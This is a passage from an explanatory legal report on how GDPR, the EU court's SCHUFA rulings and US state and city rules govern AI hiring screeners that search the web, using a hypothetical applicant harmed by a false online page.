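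The GDPR also limits what the employer may look for. European regulators advised in 2017 that employers should not assume they may use a social media profile just because it is public. The regulators said employers need a legal basis and should collect only what is relevant to the job. Stricter rules apply to religious beliefs, with an exception for facts that a person has manifestly made public herself. But the church published the page naming Harrowell as treasurer, so merely collecting that fact may be unlawful in Dublin, unlike in the United States.

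Europeans can also act earlier, by asking a search engine to remove a false page before a screener finds it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against Google that a search engine must remove a page from results for a person's name if that person shows that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't have to win a lawsuit against the author first. A letter from Harrowell's former employer might be enough. Removal would make a search less likely to return the planted page, which no American rule does. But the court ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't require Google to remove results worldwide, so a search agent running from the United States might still find the page.

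An applicant whose rights an employer ignores can sue for compensation or complain to a national regulator, which can fine the employer up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. These protections are weakest when an employer doesn't disclose its searches, because applicants then have no reason to ask about them. Unlike most rejected applicants in the US, though, they can demand a copy of their data on suspicion alone.

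### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* notes that Article 22 still applies despite the delay to the AI Act. Vendors could once argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them because they only calculated a score and the employer made the decision.

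The Court of Justice rejected that argument in a case about credit in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked what data SCHUFA held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data and said the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the outcome, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA reached the score.

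The same gap exists in hiring. If a vendor's score keeps Harrowell off the list the recruiter reads, the employer has drawn on that score about as strongly as possible. The vendor would then need one of the permitted grounds for an automated decision, such as her explicit consent or necessity for a contract. If it relied on either, she could demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The case is weaker for an applicant in the top ten, whose report a recruiter reads and might disregard. The German court had found that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost all cases, but a hiring vendor could show that its customers often ignored its rankings. No court seems to have applied the ruling to a hiring score yet.

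A second ruling, in February 2025, makes such scores easier to challenge. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Under this standard, an explanation of Harrowell's score should mention the theft story if it affected the score.

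### The rules side by side

| Rule | Does it cover a web-reading screener? | Must the employer tell her about online sources? | Can she see and correct them? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes, if it scores, ranks or flags. Plain summaries may escape | On request, after a rejection | She can correct facts, but not scores | Attorney general only |
| California's civil-rights regulations | Yes | No | Only through a lawsuit | State agency and applicants |
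| California's privacy regulations | At larger businesses, if no person properly reviews the output | Categories of information only | She can see the output. Correcting public web pages is doubtful | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Illinois's 2026 amendment | Yes | It must disclose AI use, but not clearly its sources | No | State agency and applicants |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, if the score dominates the decision | Yes, online or on request | No | Mainly the city's consumer agency |
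| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, except for most casual chatbot searches | It must disclose AI use only | She gets an explanation, but no correction | National authorities |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, usually within a month | Yes | Regulators and applicants |

### Objections and federal override

The main argument for these rules is that applicants can't protect themselves from a screener they don't know about, and an employer that has hired someone else has little reason to look for its own mistakes. Some supporters think the rules are still too weak. In October 2026, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations urged Colorado to strengthen its rules.

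Employers' most convincing objection is that they have too little time to comply. Colorado adopted its rules six weeks before they were to take effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw says would not be binding. Crenshaw also objects that the state published no estimate of compliance costs. At the public hearing, technology and banking groups also raised possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

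Human reviews could take a lot of staff time at employers with many applicants. As a hypothetical example, if an employer rejects 10,000 people, one in ten asks for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. The words "commercially reasonable" may let a company refuse some of them. Reviews could also come too late to help, because Colorado allows 30 days for the first notice and 45 for the review, and the employer has probably filled the job by then.

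Employers and vendors can also adapt their tools to avoid the definitions. Colorado's act gives vendors a reason to replace scores with summaries. That might help Harrowell a little, since a recruiter can check a sentence more easily than a number, but it could also take away her right to an explanation. California's privacy rules may lead employers to add a nominal reviewer, although a person who only clicks "approve" would not satisfy the test.

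The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States that keep such laws could also lose some broadband funding under the order. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says the order has complicated compliance in Colorado. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a statute that does.

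The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. The replacement act does not contain that ban, so this criticism mostly no longer applies. But the order also objected to laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of their free-speech rights, and the new act consists largely of disclosure requirements. California's civil-rights regulations and the Illinois ban on discriminatory AI would probably be harder to overturn, because they mostly apply long-standing discrimination law to new software.
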